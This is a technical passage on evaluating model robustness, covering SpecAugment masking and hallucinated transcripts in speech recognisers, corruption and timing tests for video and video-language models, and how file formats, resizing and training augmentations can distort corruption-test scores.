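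Heavy noise can have the same effect on small models. In the test by Saini and colleagues, the two smallest Whisper models had word error rates of 117% and 137% at the lowest SNR, mostly because they repeated phrases or made up sentences. Saini and colleagues did not cap the rates at 100% because that would hide these errors.

Invented text in transcripts is hard to detect automatically. Sayed and colleagues flagged transcripts from two Nvidia recognisers, mainly when no run of four words matched the reference. A language model then checked the flagged transcripts and confirmed fluent inventions in 1 of 185 from one recogniser and 8 of 116 from the other. Most of the rest were ordinary errors in short sentences, where one wrong word can break every run of four. The flag also missed inventions that shared a run of four words with the reference. No person checked the language model's judgements,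 but the gap between flagged and confirmed transcripts is too large for a few mistakes to explain.

A tester can get much of this information without a special detector by including recordings with silence and long pauses, counting inserted words separately, and reading the transcripts with the highest error rates. Tay and colleagues also track the 90th percentile of the error rate as the damage increases, because the worst transcripts can get worse well before the average does.

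## SpecAugment: masking spectrograms, in training and as a test

SpecAugment alters the log mel spectrogram that many speech recognisers take as input, whereas noise and echo damage the recording itself. To make a spectrogram, software cuts the recording into short overlapping slices, which typically start 10 ms apart, and measures each slice's energy in a set of frequency bands. The bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. Park and colleagues used 80 bands, so a ten-second recording becomes a grid of 80 by about 1,000 time steps.

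### Warping and masking

Let τ be the number of time steps and ν the number of bands. For time warping, the software picks a random step *w*₀, at least *W* steps from either end, and moves it earlier or later by a random distance *w* of at most *W* steps. One side of the recording stretches and the other shrinks, so the total length stays the same. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *SpecAugment on Large Scale Datasets*, define the warp with a formula that simplifies as follows, where *t*′ is the new position of step *t* and *w* is negative for a move to an earlier point:

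$$t'=\begin{cases}t+w\,\dfrac{t}{w_0} & \text{if } t\le w_0\\[2ex] t+w\,\dfrac{\tau-1-t}{\tau-1-w_0} & \text{if } t>w_0\end{cases}$$

The shift is largest at *w*₀ and shrinks to zero at both ends of the recording.

Frequency masking draws a random width *f* between 0 and *F* and a random starting band, then overwrites *f* neighbouring bands for the whole recording. Time masking draws a random width between 0 and *T* and overwrites that many consecutive time steps in all bands. Each time mask can cover at most a fraction *p* of the recording.

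SpecAugment sets the masked cells to zero. Because the spectrogram has been normalised to a mean of zero, this is the average sound level and not silence, which would have a much lower value.

A set of these parameters is called a policy. Park and colleagues wrote two for LibriSpeech, the audiobook collection, and two for Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations:

| Policy | *W* | *F* | Frequency masks | *T* | *p* | Time masks |
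|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech basic | 80 | 27 | 1 | 100 | 1.0 | 1 |
| LibriSpeech double | 80 | 27 | 2 | 100 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Switchboard mild | 40 | 15 | 2 | 70 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Switchboard strong | 40 | 27 | 2 | 70 | 0.2 | 2 |

### One recording under the double policy

Suppose the software applies the LibriSpeech double policy to a ten-second recording and makes these random draws:

| Operation | Draw | Result |
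|---|---|---|
| Time warping | step 400 moves 60 steps later | the first 4.0 seconds last 4.6, and the other 6.0 last 5.4 |
| Frequency mask | 20 bands, from band 11 | hides roughly 300 to 1,100 Hz |
| Frequency mask | 12 bands, from band 51 | hides roughly 2,700 to 4,100 Hz |
| Time mask | 70 steps, from step 200 | hides 0.7 seconds |
| Time mask | 40 steps, from step 650 | hides 0.4 seconds |

(The frequencies assume bands that run up to 8 kHz.) The frequency masks leave 60% of the bands and the time masks leave 89% of the steps, so 0.60 × 0.89, or 53%, of the grid stays unmasked. The widest possible masks, with no overlap, would leave only 26 bands and 800 steps, hiding 74% of the grid. On average, the policy hides a little over a third of the grid.

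Short recordings can lose far more, since with *p* at 1.0, two masks of 100 steps can hide almost all of a two-second recording. The Switchboard policies prevent this by setting *p* to 0.2, so two masks can hide at most 40% of the steps.

Masking doesn't change the reference transcript. So if a one-second mask covers two or three words, training still pushes the network to produce them, which it can only do from the surrounding words.

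### The 2019 results

Park and colleagues tested the policies on Listen, Attend and Spell networks, a type of recogniser that turns a spectrogram directly into text. The name LAS-6-1280 means that the network has six recurrent layers for processing sound, each 1,280 units wide. These are the word error rates (WER) on LibriSpeech's "test-other" set, which contains the speakers that an earlier recogniser found harder to transcribe:

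| Network | Training schedule | No augmentation | Basic policy | Double policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAS-4-1024 | B | 13.4% | 10.0% | 9.2% |
| LAS-4-1024 | D, twice as long | 13.3% | 9.2% | 8.3% |
| LAS-6-1280 | D | 12.9% | 8.7% | 7.7% |

For LAS-6-1280, the double policy cut errors by 40%. None of these figures includes a separate language model, which helps a recogniser choose likely word sequences. With one, the double policy cut the same network's error rate from 10.5% to 6.5%. After about 24 days of training, LAS-6-1280 reached 6.8% without a language model and 5.8% with one, compared with 7.5% for the best earlier system. On Switchboard, the mild policy lowered the WER from 11.2% to 7.2%, and the strong policy did about as well.

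To see which operations mattered, Park and colleagues removed them one at a time from the basic policy, using the smaller network and schedule B:

| Operations used | WER on test-other |
|---|---|
| All three | 10.0% |
| No time warping | 10.1% |
| No frequency mask | 11.0% |
| No time mask | 10.9% |

Removing either mask worsened the result by about one point, while the whole policy improved it by 3.4 points. The benefits of the two kinds of mask therefore overlap, and either one alone provides most of the improvement. Park and colleagues conclude that time warping has a small but real effect, but a difference of 0.1 points is too small to establish this without repeated runs. They also note that warping takes the most computing time and recommend dropping it first.

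*SapAugment* (Hu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020) tested SpecAugment on a Transformer, a newer type of network without recurrent layers. SpecAugment reduced the WER on test-other from 11.5% to 9.4% with 960 hours of training speech and from 30.9% to 24.5% with 100 hours. These relative reductions of 18% and 21% are much smaller than the 40% for LAS-6-1280. The paper's own method masks recordings more heavily if they are easier for the network, and also mixes pieces of other recordings into the speech. With 100 hours, it reached a WER of 21.5%, compared with 22.3% for the same operations without the adjustment for difficulty.

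### From over-fitting to under-fitting

A network over-fits when it adapts so closely to its training recordings that it does much worse on new ones. SpecAugment makes over-fitting less likely by drawing new masks each time a recording comes up. In Park and colleagues' training curves, the augmented network under-fitted instead, meaning that it no longer fitted its training data closely, even when measured on the unmasked recordings.

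Larger networks and longer training are well-known remedies for under-fitting, and the LibriSpeech results fit this account. Doubling the training schedule barely helped LAS-4-1024 without masks (13.4% to 13.3%), but with the double policy it lowered the WER from 9.2% to 8.3%. Moving to the larger network also helped somewhat more with masks than without. SpecAugment's best scores therefore depend on heavy computing as well as on the masks, and a developer who adds masks to a small network with a short schedule should expect worse scores.

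### Masks that adapt to length

Two time masks hide a large part of a short recording and very little of a long one. In the large-scale follow-up, Park and colleagues made both the number of time masks and their maximum width proportional to the recording's length:

$$m_T=\min\big(20,\ \lfloor 0.04\,\tau\rfloor\big),\qquad T=\lfloor 0.04\,\tau\rfloor$$

A two-second recording gets eight masks of at most 0.08 seconds each, and a ten-second recording gets twenty of at most 0.4 seconds each. Scaling the masks with recording length lowered LAS-6-1280's WER on test-other from 6.8% to 6.0% without a language model.

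The gain may not come from adapting to length. On a ten-second recording, the new policy hides about a third of the time steps on average, in many short gaps, while the double policy hides about a tenth, in two long ones. Either difference could also have helped. On Google's much larger and more varied training data, the researchers found no adaptive policy that beat fixed masks.

Developers still use the method widely, often without time warping. *MultiMed-ST* (2025), on translating medical speech, keeps both kinds of mask but omits warping because of the computation it requires. *PACE* (2026) uses similar masks to stabilise audio models that learn new tasks one after another. Outside audio, *Time-Masked Transformers with Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for Neural Speech Decoding* (2025) applies time masks to brain recordings to train a system that turns attempted speech into text. Masking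 groups of electrodes, the rough equivalent of frequency masking, worked less well.

### Whether the masks help against noise

There is little direct evidence on whether SpecAugment makes speech models more robust to noise, and that evidence is mixed. The gains on LibriSpeech's test-other set don't settle the question, because a speaker can be hard to transcribe for reasons other than noise.

The follow-up offers the best comparison. Park and colleagues trained the same recogniser on clean speech, on clean speech with SpecAugment, and on speech to which a simulator had added noise and room echo. They also tried a mixture of 80% masked clean speech and 20% simulated noisy speech. These are some of the word error rates, in per cent:

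| Training data | Voice search | Voice search with simulated noise | Telephone | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6.7 | 14.3 | 10.3 | 11.3 |
| Clean with SpecAugment | 6.2 | 12.9 | 7.2 | 10.3 |
| Simulated noise and rooms | 6.6 | 9.6 | 7.8 | 11.8 |
| Mixture | 6.3 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 10.4 |

Noise raised the error rate of the recogniser trained on clean speech by 7.6 points. SpecAugment reduced this increase only to 6.7 points, while training on simulated noise reduced it to 3.0. This comparison favours noise training, because the same simulator produced both the training noise and the noisy test. On unaltered telephone and YouTube recordings, SpecAugment did better than noise training. It therefore seems to help with the ordinary variety of real recordings, but to be a poor substitute for noise training when the test is very noisy. The mixture came close to the best result on every test.

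Oglic, Cvetkovic and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust Waveform-Based Acoustic Models*, found no reliable benefit from SpecAugment on Aurora-4, a test with six types of background noise and several microphones. With their best audio preprocessing, the average WER was 19.1% after training on clean speech, and 19.7% and 21.4% with two versions of SpecAugment. Training with white noise, filters and simulated rooms lowered it to 13.4%. With different preprocessing, one version of SpecAugment helped slightly.

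Oglic and colleagues suspect that the masks mainly stop recurrent networks from memorising. Hu and colleagues found gains with a Transformer, which is evidence against this. A likelier explanation is that the network in the Aurora-4 experiment processed only 11 time steps at once, about a tenth of a second. A mask of up to ten steps could hide nearly all of that input and leave no context for filling the gap.

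*A Comparison of Speech Data Augmentation Methods Using S3PRL Toolkit* (2023) found that SpecAugment made little difference to two pretrained speech models on the original test sets, and that models trained with noise or speed changes were more robust on more realistic recordings.

### What masking would measure as a test

SpecAugment is a training method, not a benchmark, so Park and colleagues tested every network on unmasked recordings and defined no severity levels or robustness score. *On Using SpecAugment for End-to-End Speech Translation* (2019) also applies the masks only during training.

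A tester can also use SpecAugment's masks to find out which frequency bands a recogniser depends on. If hiding one group of bands raises the word error rate by ten points and hiding another raises it by one, the recogniser relies much more on the first group. Time masks mainly test how the recogniser behaves when part of the speech is missing. It may leave a gap, guess the missing words from context or produce repeated or invented text. A correct transcription of a masked word is evidence that the recogniser guessed the word well rather than recognised its sound.

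Few tests of this kind have been published, and each uses its own masks. *An Empirical Analysis on the Vulnerabilities of End-to-End Speech Segregation Models* (2022) filtered out selected frequency bands before a network separated two overlapping voices. The network was very sensitive to losing the lowest harmonics, which telephone lines also remove. *Large scale evaluation of importance maps in automatic speech recognition* (2020) hid small regions of time and frequency to find out which ones a recogniser needed for each word. The recogniser could still identify "actually" when only a patch between 400 and 3,200 Hz remained, but the amount it needed varied greatly between words, which an average over many words can hide.

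The largest test with time masks is by Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* They silenced 10%, 20% or 30% of each recording, in several chunks, for nine recognisers. These are some of the results at 30% on Fair-Speech, a collection of sentences read aloud by people in the United States:

| Recogniser | Clean WER | WER with masks | Inserted words | Repetitions among them |
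|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 4.7% | 33.9% | 1,353 | 3% |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 6.6% | 35.8% | 4,552 | 30% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 7.8% | 36.8% | 10,365 | 35% |
| Whisper small | 11.5% | 57.8% | 51,797 | 86% |

Ginjala and colleagues link Qwen3-ASR's lower WER under masking to its compressing the audio less than Canary-Qwen does. However, the WER of the first three recognisers rose by almost the same amount, about 29 points, so their order under masking only repeats their order on clean speech. The rise is roughly what we would expect if they had only lost the words in the silenced 30%. The inserted words are more informative. Whisper large-v3 inserted almost eight times as many as Qwen3-ASR, and Whisper small often got stuck repeating a phrase.

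### Setting up a masking test

Masking the recording is usually better than masking the spectrogram, because some recognisers take the waveform directly and others divide the spectrogram into different numbers of frequency bands. A mask of 27 bands would hide about a third of the input to Whisper small, which uses 80 bands, but only about a fifth of the input to Whisper large-v3, which uses 128. A tester can silence stretches of the waveform instead of using time masks, and apply a band-stop filter, which removes a chosen range of frequencies, instead of using frequency masks.

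To compare frequency bands, a tester can divide the spectrum into eight groups of ten mel bands and mask one group at a time. The lowest group is only about 250 Hz wide and the highest more than 2,000 Hz, so the tester should report each group's limits in hertz. With random masks, as used in training, the tester would get only an average over all positions and could not tell which bands matter.

The effect of time masking depends on the length of each gap as well as the total time masked. In *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022) always silenced half of each recording but varied the length of the gaps. Some recognisers did worst with gaps of around 100 ms and best with gaps of 50 ms or less. A score reported for "30% masked" audio is therefore hard to interpret without the gap length.

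The choice of filling for the gap can also change the result. Silence has abrupt edges and may cause a recogniser to invent text, while average-level filling resembles the training data of a recogniser trained with SpecAugment. In the follow-up, Park and colleagues had to fill the time masks with random noise because constant values made training unstable. Adolfi and colleagues tested noise-filled gaps separately from silent ones, which is a sensible way to check whether a result depends on the filling.

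The tester should score words under the masks separately from words outside them. Errors on fully hidden words are unavoidable unless the model can infer them from context, whereas errors elsewhere show that the masks also harm recognition of words they don't cover. Masking the whole recording changes the correct answer. *AnchorPrompt* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about audio, silences between 20% and 100% of the recording in chunks of 100 ms. At 100%, it treats a refusal to answer as the desired response, since the recording no longer contains any evidence.

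A mask removes a rectangle of the spectrogram and leaves the rest untouched, so it doesn't reproduce street noise or echo. Street noise adds energy to many bands at once, and its level changes from moment to moment, but some of the speech usually remains audible. Echo smears each sound into the ones that follow. Ginjala and colleagues report that Qwen3-ASR had a WER of 33.9% with 30% of the audio silenced, but only 7.4% with noise as strong as the speech and 5.0% in a simulated room with a one-second reverberation time. A tester therefore needs to add traffic noise to find out how well a recogniser works in traffic.

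## Testing video models with damaged frames and disrupted timing

A video is a sequence of still frames, and a video model usually processes only a sample of them. Testers can apply any ImageNet-C corruption to every frame, but this misses much of what goes wrong with video. Damage can stay in one place or change from frame to frame, an error in one frame can spread to later ones, and frames can be repeated, out of order or missing.

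### Damage that persists, flickers or spreads

Suppose a camera films a grey wall, and a tester adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 16 frames, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. She can draw fresh noise for every frame, which resembles camera grain in poor light, or add one fixed pattern to all the frames, which resembles dirt on the lens. Any single frame looks equally bad either way, but the sequences differ (leaving clipping aside):

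| Standard deviation | Fresh noise in every frame | One fixed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Noise left after averaging the 16 frames | 0.2/√16 = 0.05 | 0.20 |
| False change from one frame to the next | 0.2 × √2 = 0.28 | 0 |

A model that pools frames can average out most of the noise that changes from frame to frame, but none of the noise that stays the same. A model that detects movement has more trouble with changing noise, because it makes even a still wall flicker. A score for "Gaussian noise" on video is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester reports which kind was used.

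Severity levels can also be harder to compare when each uses different random noise. *DISTRACT* (2026), a test of models that combine video with text, draws one noise pattern for each frame and multiplies it by a larger number at each higher severity, so the severities differ only in the strength of the noise.

Compression errors spread because video formats save space by storing most frames as changes to other frames. If part of one frame is lost in transmission, the frames built on it are wrong too. To reproduce this, a tester has to damage the compressed file itself rather than save every frame as a poor JPEG. *Robust Test-time Video-Text Retrieval* (2026) criticises earlier video tests for relying on frame-by-frame damage. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026), which tests software that robots use to find their position, compresses whole sequences to a fixed data rate. This degrades complex scenes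 most, causing blocky patches and smearing over time.

Timing faults can leave every picture intact. These are the usual ones, applied to a clip of eight frames:

| Operation | Frames the model could receive |
|---|---|
| Dropping | 1 2 4 5 7 8 |
| Freezing | 1 2 2 4 5 5 5 8 |
| Lower frame rate | 1 3 5 7 |
| Shuffling inside segments of four | 3 1 4 2 7 8 5 6 |
| Shuffling segments of two | 5 6 1 2 7 8 3 4 |
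| Reversal | 8 7 6 5 4 3 2 1 |

The tester should check which frames the model actually looks at, since dropping a frame that it would have skipped changes nothing.

### Action recognition in 2021 and 2022

Two older studies measured these effects on networks that identify the action in a short clip. Both used Kinetics, which contains clips of human activities, and Something-Something V2 (SSv2), which shows people doing simple things with everyday objects. The networks are dated, so their rankings are of historical interest, but the contrast between the datasets still matters.

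Yi, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions*, took 200 Kinetics classes and 87 SSv2 classes and applied 12 corruptions at five severities. Six affect each frame separately (shot noise, rain, fog, contrast, brightness and colour saturation). The other six depend on several frames: motion blur, a lower frame rate, two kinds of H.265 video compression, bit errors and lost data packets. The main score is the mean performance under corruption (mPC), and dividing it by clean accuracy gives the relative score (rPC):

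$$\mathrm{mPC}=\frac{1}{12}\sum_{c=1}^{12}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}A_{c,s},\qquad \mathrm{rPC}=\frac{\mathrm{mPC}}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

$A_{c,s}$ is the accuracy under corruption *c* at severity *s*. In the main comparison of eight networks, all trained on clean clips, TimeSformer had the highest mPC on both datasets. Its accuracy fell from 82.2% to 71.4% on Kinetics and from 60.5% to 49.7% on SSv2. It was the only Transformer, but it was also the largest network, with 121.3 million parameters against 46.4 million for the next largest, so the effects of design and size can't be separated in this comparison.

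The losses across the eight networks, in percentage points, were:

| Corruption | Kinetics subset | SSv2 subset |
|---|---|---|
| Lower frame rate | 0.7–1.9 | 3.4–11.9 |
| Packet loss | 6.5–7.6 | 6.0–8.5 |
| Bit errors | 9.5–12.5 | 11.5–14.4 |
| Motion blur | 11.4–22.4 | 15.4–28.4 |

These ranges come from the full results; the paper's text gives slightly narrower ones for Kinetics. Packet loss did similar harm on both datasets, probably because it damages the frames as well as the timing. Lowering the frame rate leaves the remaining frames intact and had little effect on Kinetics.

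Yi and colleagues also trained a 3D ResNet-18 network with Gaussian noise. Its accuracy on shot noise in the Kinetics subset rose from 47.7% to 61.9%, but its mPC fell from 53.3% to 50.1%. They conjecture that random noise in each frame adds false information about movement. Training another copy with noise that stays fixed through each clip would test this. The conjecture doesn't obviously explain why accuracy on fog fell by almost 12 points.

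Schiappa, Biyani and colleagues (2022), in *A Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models*, used the full Kinetics and SSv2 test data and two smaller collections, UCF101 and HMDB51. Their "90 perturbations" are 18 types at five severities: four of noise, three of blur, three of compression, three of camera motion and five of timing. They tested six networks, four of them on SSv2, and reported two scores:

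$$\gamma^a=1-\frac{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{damaged}}}{100},\qquad \gamma^r=1-\frac{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{damaged}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

Like ImageNet-C's relative mCE, the absolute score, γᵃ, favours weak models: one with 40% clean accuracy scores 0.60 even if it gets every damaged clip wrong. The relative score, γʳ, is the share of clean accuracy that remains, the same quantity as rPC. These are relative scores for two of the networks, as percentages:

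| Perturbation | SlowFast, Kinetics | TimeSformer, Kinetics | SlowFast, SSv2 | TimeSformer, SSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sampling rate | 92 | 96 | 64 | 98 |
| Changed sampling rate and reversal | 92 | 96 | 22 | 46 |
| Shuffling inside segments | 89 | 95 | 58 | 98 |
| Shuffling whole segments | 96 | 97 | 48 | 74 |
| Freezing | 95 | 99 | 49 | 76 |
| Same rotation in every frame | 70 | 82 | 76 | 71 |
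| New rotation in every frame | 83 | 97 | 10 | 73 |

On Kinetics, playing the clip backwards cost nothing beyond the change in sampling rate. (The two rows also match to two decimals for every network on UCF101 and HMDB51, which is so exact that a copying error is possible.)

The rotation tests compare persistent damage, where the angle is fixed, with flickering damage, where it changes in every frame. Schiappa and colleagues report that the networks were more robust to a changing rotation than to a fixed one, perhaps because some frames end up nearly upright, and they describe the results on SSv2 as similar. But their figures show the reverse for three of the four networks on SSv2. SlowFast kept 76% of its accuracy under a fixed rotation and only 10% under a changing one. This is probably because a changing angle creates false movement, which does more harm when the label depends on movement.

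Yi and colleagues found that larger networks were generally more robust. In the later study, however, X3D, with 3.8 million parameters, kept 80% of its Kinetics accuracy, the same share as I3D, with 28 million.

### When order decides the answer

Many Kinetics labels can be identified from a single frame, while SSv2 has pairs of labels that can't be told apart from one frame, such as "moving something from left to right" and "moving something from right to left". If a network ignores frame order, a timing test on Kinetics will show almost no loss of accuracy, and the tester may mistake this for robustness.

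Some Kinetics classes do depend on frame order, though. *Only Time Can Tell* (2019) had people identify actions in ordinary and shuffled clips to find the classes that need timing. Shuffling suits this purpose because it keeps every frame, whereas showing a single frame removes most of the pictures. According to *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025), the resulting set contains 32 classes from Kinetics and 18 from Something-Something. If those 32 were the only order-dependent classes among the 400, and every class had the same number of clips, failing on all of them would lower average accuracy by at most eight points. Testers should therefore score such classes separately.

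When labels depend on frame order, reordering the frames can also change the correct answer. If a clip of a cup moving from left to right is played backwards, the cup moves from right to left, and a network that correctly reports this is marked wrong if the tester keeps the old label. On a test made only of such pairs, a perfect network would fall from 100% to 0%, a relative score of zero, while a network that chose a direction at random would average 50% both times and keep a relative score of 100%.

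Schiappa and colleagues recognise that reversing an SSv2 clip can turn it into another action, but they do not mention relabelling the reversed clips. Their SSv2 reversal scores therefore count some correct answers as failures and are not a reliable measure of robustness. A tester can avoid this by swapping the labels of opposite actions and leaving out actions that make no sense backwards. For shuffled or frozen clips, the tester can show a sample to people and keep only the clips they still label correctly.

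*INFACT* (Yang, Min and colleagues, 2026) uses 9,800 questions to test video-language models, which take a clip and answer in text. For damage that preserves the correct answer, such as blur or a misleading subtitle, the Resist Rate is the share of initially correct answers that stay correct. For shuffling and reversal, the test uses only questions that depend on order, and the Temporal Sensitivity Score is the share of initially correct answers that the model changes. Higher is better on both scores. Many of the openly available models scored near zero on temporal sensitivity for questions that also need world knowledge, such as whether someone performs the steps of a repair in the right order.

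A fragile model that changes its answer after any disturbance will also get a good sensitivity score, so the score needs to be read alongside the Resist Rate. Some of the repair clips already have their steps out of order, and "incorrect" usually remains the right answer after they are shuffled again. If the order-dependent set includes these clips, models that correctly keep that answer will get a lower score.

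### Recent tests of video-language models

*Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025) shows that a timing test can mislead. It dropped or shuffled frames with a probability of 0.2 in 200 videos. Accuracy did not fall for Google's Gemini 1.5 models and rose by 3.2% for the small ShareGPT4Video-8B, and the paper counts both results as robustness. Anthropic's Claude models lost more accuracy, possibly, according to the paper, because they rely more on timing. If so, the larger loss could be a sign of better understanding.

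Lee (2026), in *Accuracy Without Grounding*, offers a useful check. He asked 16 openly available models the same 600 questions with a black screen, one repeated frame, shuffled frames and the original video. Three of them had these accuracies, in per cent:

| Model | Black screen | One frame | Shuffled | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 35.1 | 44.3 | 62.8 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.3 | 42.5 | 57.2 | 63.0 |
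| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, compressed | 37.7 | 48.2 | 62.5 | 70.3 |

Most of the benefit came from seeing several different frames, and restoring their order added at most 7.8 points. Lee concludes that no current design uses temporal order at the resolution he tested. That conclusion is too strong, because a gain of 7.8 points on 600 questions is nearly three standard errors, even if we treat the two runs as separate samples. The results do show that these questions are a poor test of timing.

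Test questions can also fail to reveal damage to the picture. Strong H.264 compression lowered the accuracy of Qwen2-VL-7B only from 61.1% to 60.2%, but across Lee's three main models, 10% to 13% of answers changed at some level of compression. Answers that became right largely offset those that became wrong. In *Chat with AI* (2025), cutting videos to 200 kilobits per second turned only 8% of answers from right to wrong, because most questions needed only a rough view. A model can recognize what a player is doing in a poor picture but can't count the spectators.

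In *GRAPE-Bench*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present the best-designed recent test with damaged video. They pair every artificially corrupted clip with its clean original and ask the same questions about both. They also check that each question needs the video, which deals with much of the black-screen problem. The 32,523 questions cover 12 corruptions. Driving clips have rain, snow, night and fog, while everyday clips have a wet lens, obstructed glass, poor exposure, blur, low data rate and bit errors. Each clip has three questions of increasing difficulty, which makes it possible to spot a model that does well on hard questions but misses something as basic as a red light.

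The 23 openly available models lost between 7.8 and 11.4 points. These are some of the results, with clean accuracy worked out from the published losses:

| Model | Clean (%) | Corrupted (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 88.1 | 80.3 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next 125B | 87.6 | 78.6 | 9.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.2 | 75.1 | 8.1 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 8B | 79.1 | 69.4 | 9.7 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 8B | 76.9 | 67.1 | 9.8 |
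| Qwen3.5 2B | 75.1 | 63.8 | 11.3 |

Even Qwen3.6 made about two-thirds more errors. *Are Video Reasoning Models Ready to Go Outside?* (He and Boo, 2026) reports drops of up to 35% under weather, obstruction and camera motion, but that is a worst result, not an average across a suite.

*GRAPE-Bench* has no scale of severities and doesn't test dropped, frozen or reordered frames, so anyone testing timing needs to add those. Its most valuable feature is a second set of 572 driving clips filmed in real rain, snow, fog or darkness. MiniCPM-V 4.5 beat Cosmos-Reason2 8B under all four artificial driving conditions but lost to it under all four real ones. The real clips come from other collections and have different questions, so the weather may not be the only cause of the reversal. They also have no clean versions, so He and colleagues can report accuracy on them but not how much the weather reduced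 it.

Training on the artificially damaged set still improved Qwen3.5-9B from 76.7% to 81.1% on the real clips. Some of that gain may come from practice with the style of question. Training the same model on the clean versions would test this.

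## Checking that a good score means robustness

A model's score on a corruption test can rise without the model becoming more robust. In image tests, the software used to prepare the images can change the score, and so can training on images that resemble the test images. Even when a score is valid, the model may not perform as well on the changes it encounters in real use.

### File formats, resizing and software versions

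Ford and colleagues trained Inception v3, an image classifier, on pictures with Gaussian noise, then tested it on the most severe Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. It was 57% accurate when they added the noise in memory, but only 10% accurate on the released JPEG files, which have the same type and strength of noise but are compressed. It labelled one noisy picture "space shuttle" with 99% confidence and the JPEG version "submarine" with 52% confidence, although people can hardly tell the two apart.

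Ford and colleagues attribute the drop to JPEG compression. JPEG divides a picture into small blocks, represents each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and stores the fine ones less precisely. Gaussian noise gives every pixel its own random value, so much of it consists of fine patterns. Compression removes some of these fine patterns and makes neighbouring pixel values depend on each other. The network had probably learnt to ignore one specific kind of noise, and the files contain a slightly different kind.

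The difference also changes the verdict on noise training. These are the average accuracies over all five severities of Gaussian noise:

| Version of the test | Ordinary network | Network trained on noise | Gain from noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added in memory | 40.3% | 67.5% | 27.2 points |
| Released JPEG files | 36.6% | 40.3% | 3.7 points |

Both rows are correct, but they measure different things. The second is probably closer to ordinary use, because most photographs reach a classifier as compressed files. The paper's overall averages for the two versions are not comparable because Ford and colleagues could not run motion blur, snow and frost in memory.

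This problem shows up when the same model gets different scores for the same corruption and severity. Keeping the versions of each corruption separate fixes it. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) lists 38 corruption types, which cover 20 distinct corruptions because 18 were scored both in memory and from files.

Resizing can change a model's score even on undamaged images. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise*, resized clean ImageNet photographs with two common libraries, Pillow and OpenCV, using three methods in each. The accuracy of one ResNet-50 ranged from 76.7% to 78.0%. When both libraries used bilinear interpolation, accuracy differed by 0.6 points. Across their experiments, Wang and colleagues reported that ResNet-50's accuracy varied by 1 to 5 points. The software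 used to open the JPEG files usually had a much smaller effect. The same network's accuracy stayed within 0.03 points across Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg.

A difference of one or two points is as large as many of the effects testers want to measure. If a tester resizes the clean images with one library and the corrupted images with another, part of the measured drop in score may come from the resizing.

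It also matters whether the tester corrupts a picture before or after resizing it. Suppose a tester adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.38, which is severity 5 in ImageNet-C, to a picture 448 pixels wide and then shrinks it to 224 pixels by averaging each block of four pixels. Ignoring clipping, averaging four independent values halves the noise to 0.19, which is close to severity 3. A blur with a radius of 10 pixels likewise shrinks to about 5 pixels. Corrupting the picture after resizing it would keep the full severity.

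A tester should therefore publish these details with the score:

- whether the corrupted pictures are the released files or the tester's own, and in the second case the library, its version and the random seed
- the file format and, for JPEG, the quality setting, or a statement that the corruption took place in memory
- the library, version and method used for resizing
- the order of resizing, cropping and corrupting, and the final size in pixels
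- the severity settings
- the data and augmentations used to train the model

It also helps to test a publicly released model the same way and compare its score with the published one. If the weights are the same but the scores differ by several points, the images were prepared differently.

### Augmentations that resemble the test

Developers who want a fair result on ImageNet-C leave its 15 corruptions out of training. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, argue that this isn't enough. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with one augmentation each and tested them on motion blur, which was left out of training. Shifting, shearing and rotating the training pictures helped considerably, while changing their colours did not. The training method overlaid several altered copies of each picture, and overlapping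 shifted copies look much like a blur.

To measure such similarity, Mintun and colleagues use a classifier trained with only ordinary augmentation. For a picture *x*, let $\hat f(x)$ be the list of numbers in the classifier's last hidden layer. The effect of an operation *t*, such as a shift or a blur, is the average change it makes to these numbers:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

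The minimal sample distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then

$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\rVert$$

Here *A* is a sample of 100,000 operations that the augmentation method can produce, and the second term is the average effect of the corruption. The formula uses the nearest augmentation because a network needs only a few similar training examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained it.

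A simple example shows why the average would mislead. Suppose a corruption lies at 10 on a line, and an augmentation method produces operations at 0, 1, 2 and 9. Their average is 3, which is 7 away from the corruption, but the nearest operation is only 1 away. If the network has learnt from that operation, it will probably handle the corruption.

Mintun and colleagues trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine basic augmentations and measured how far each combination was from each corruption in CIFAR-10-C. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between this distance and the error rate was above 0.6, so networks generally made fewer errors on corruptions that resembled their training augmentations. Brightness was an exception.

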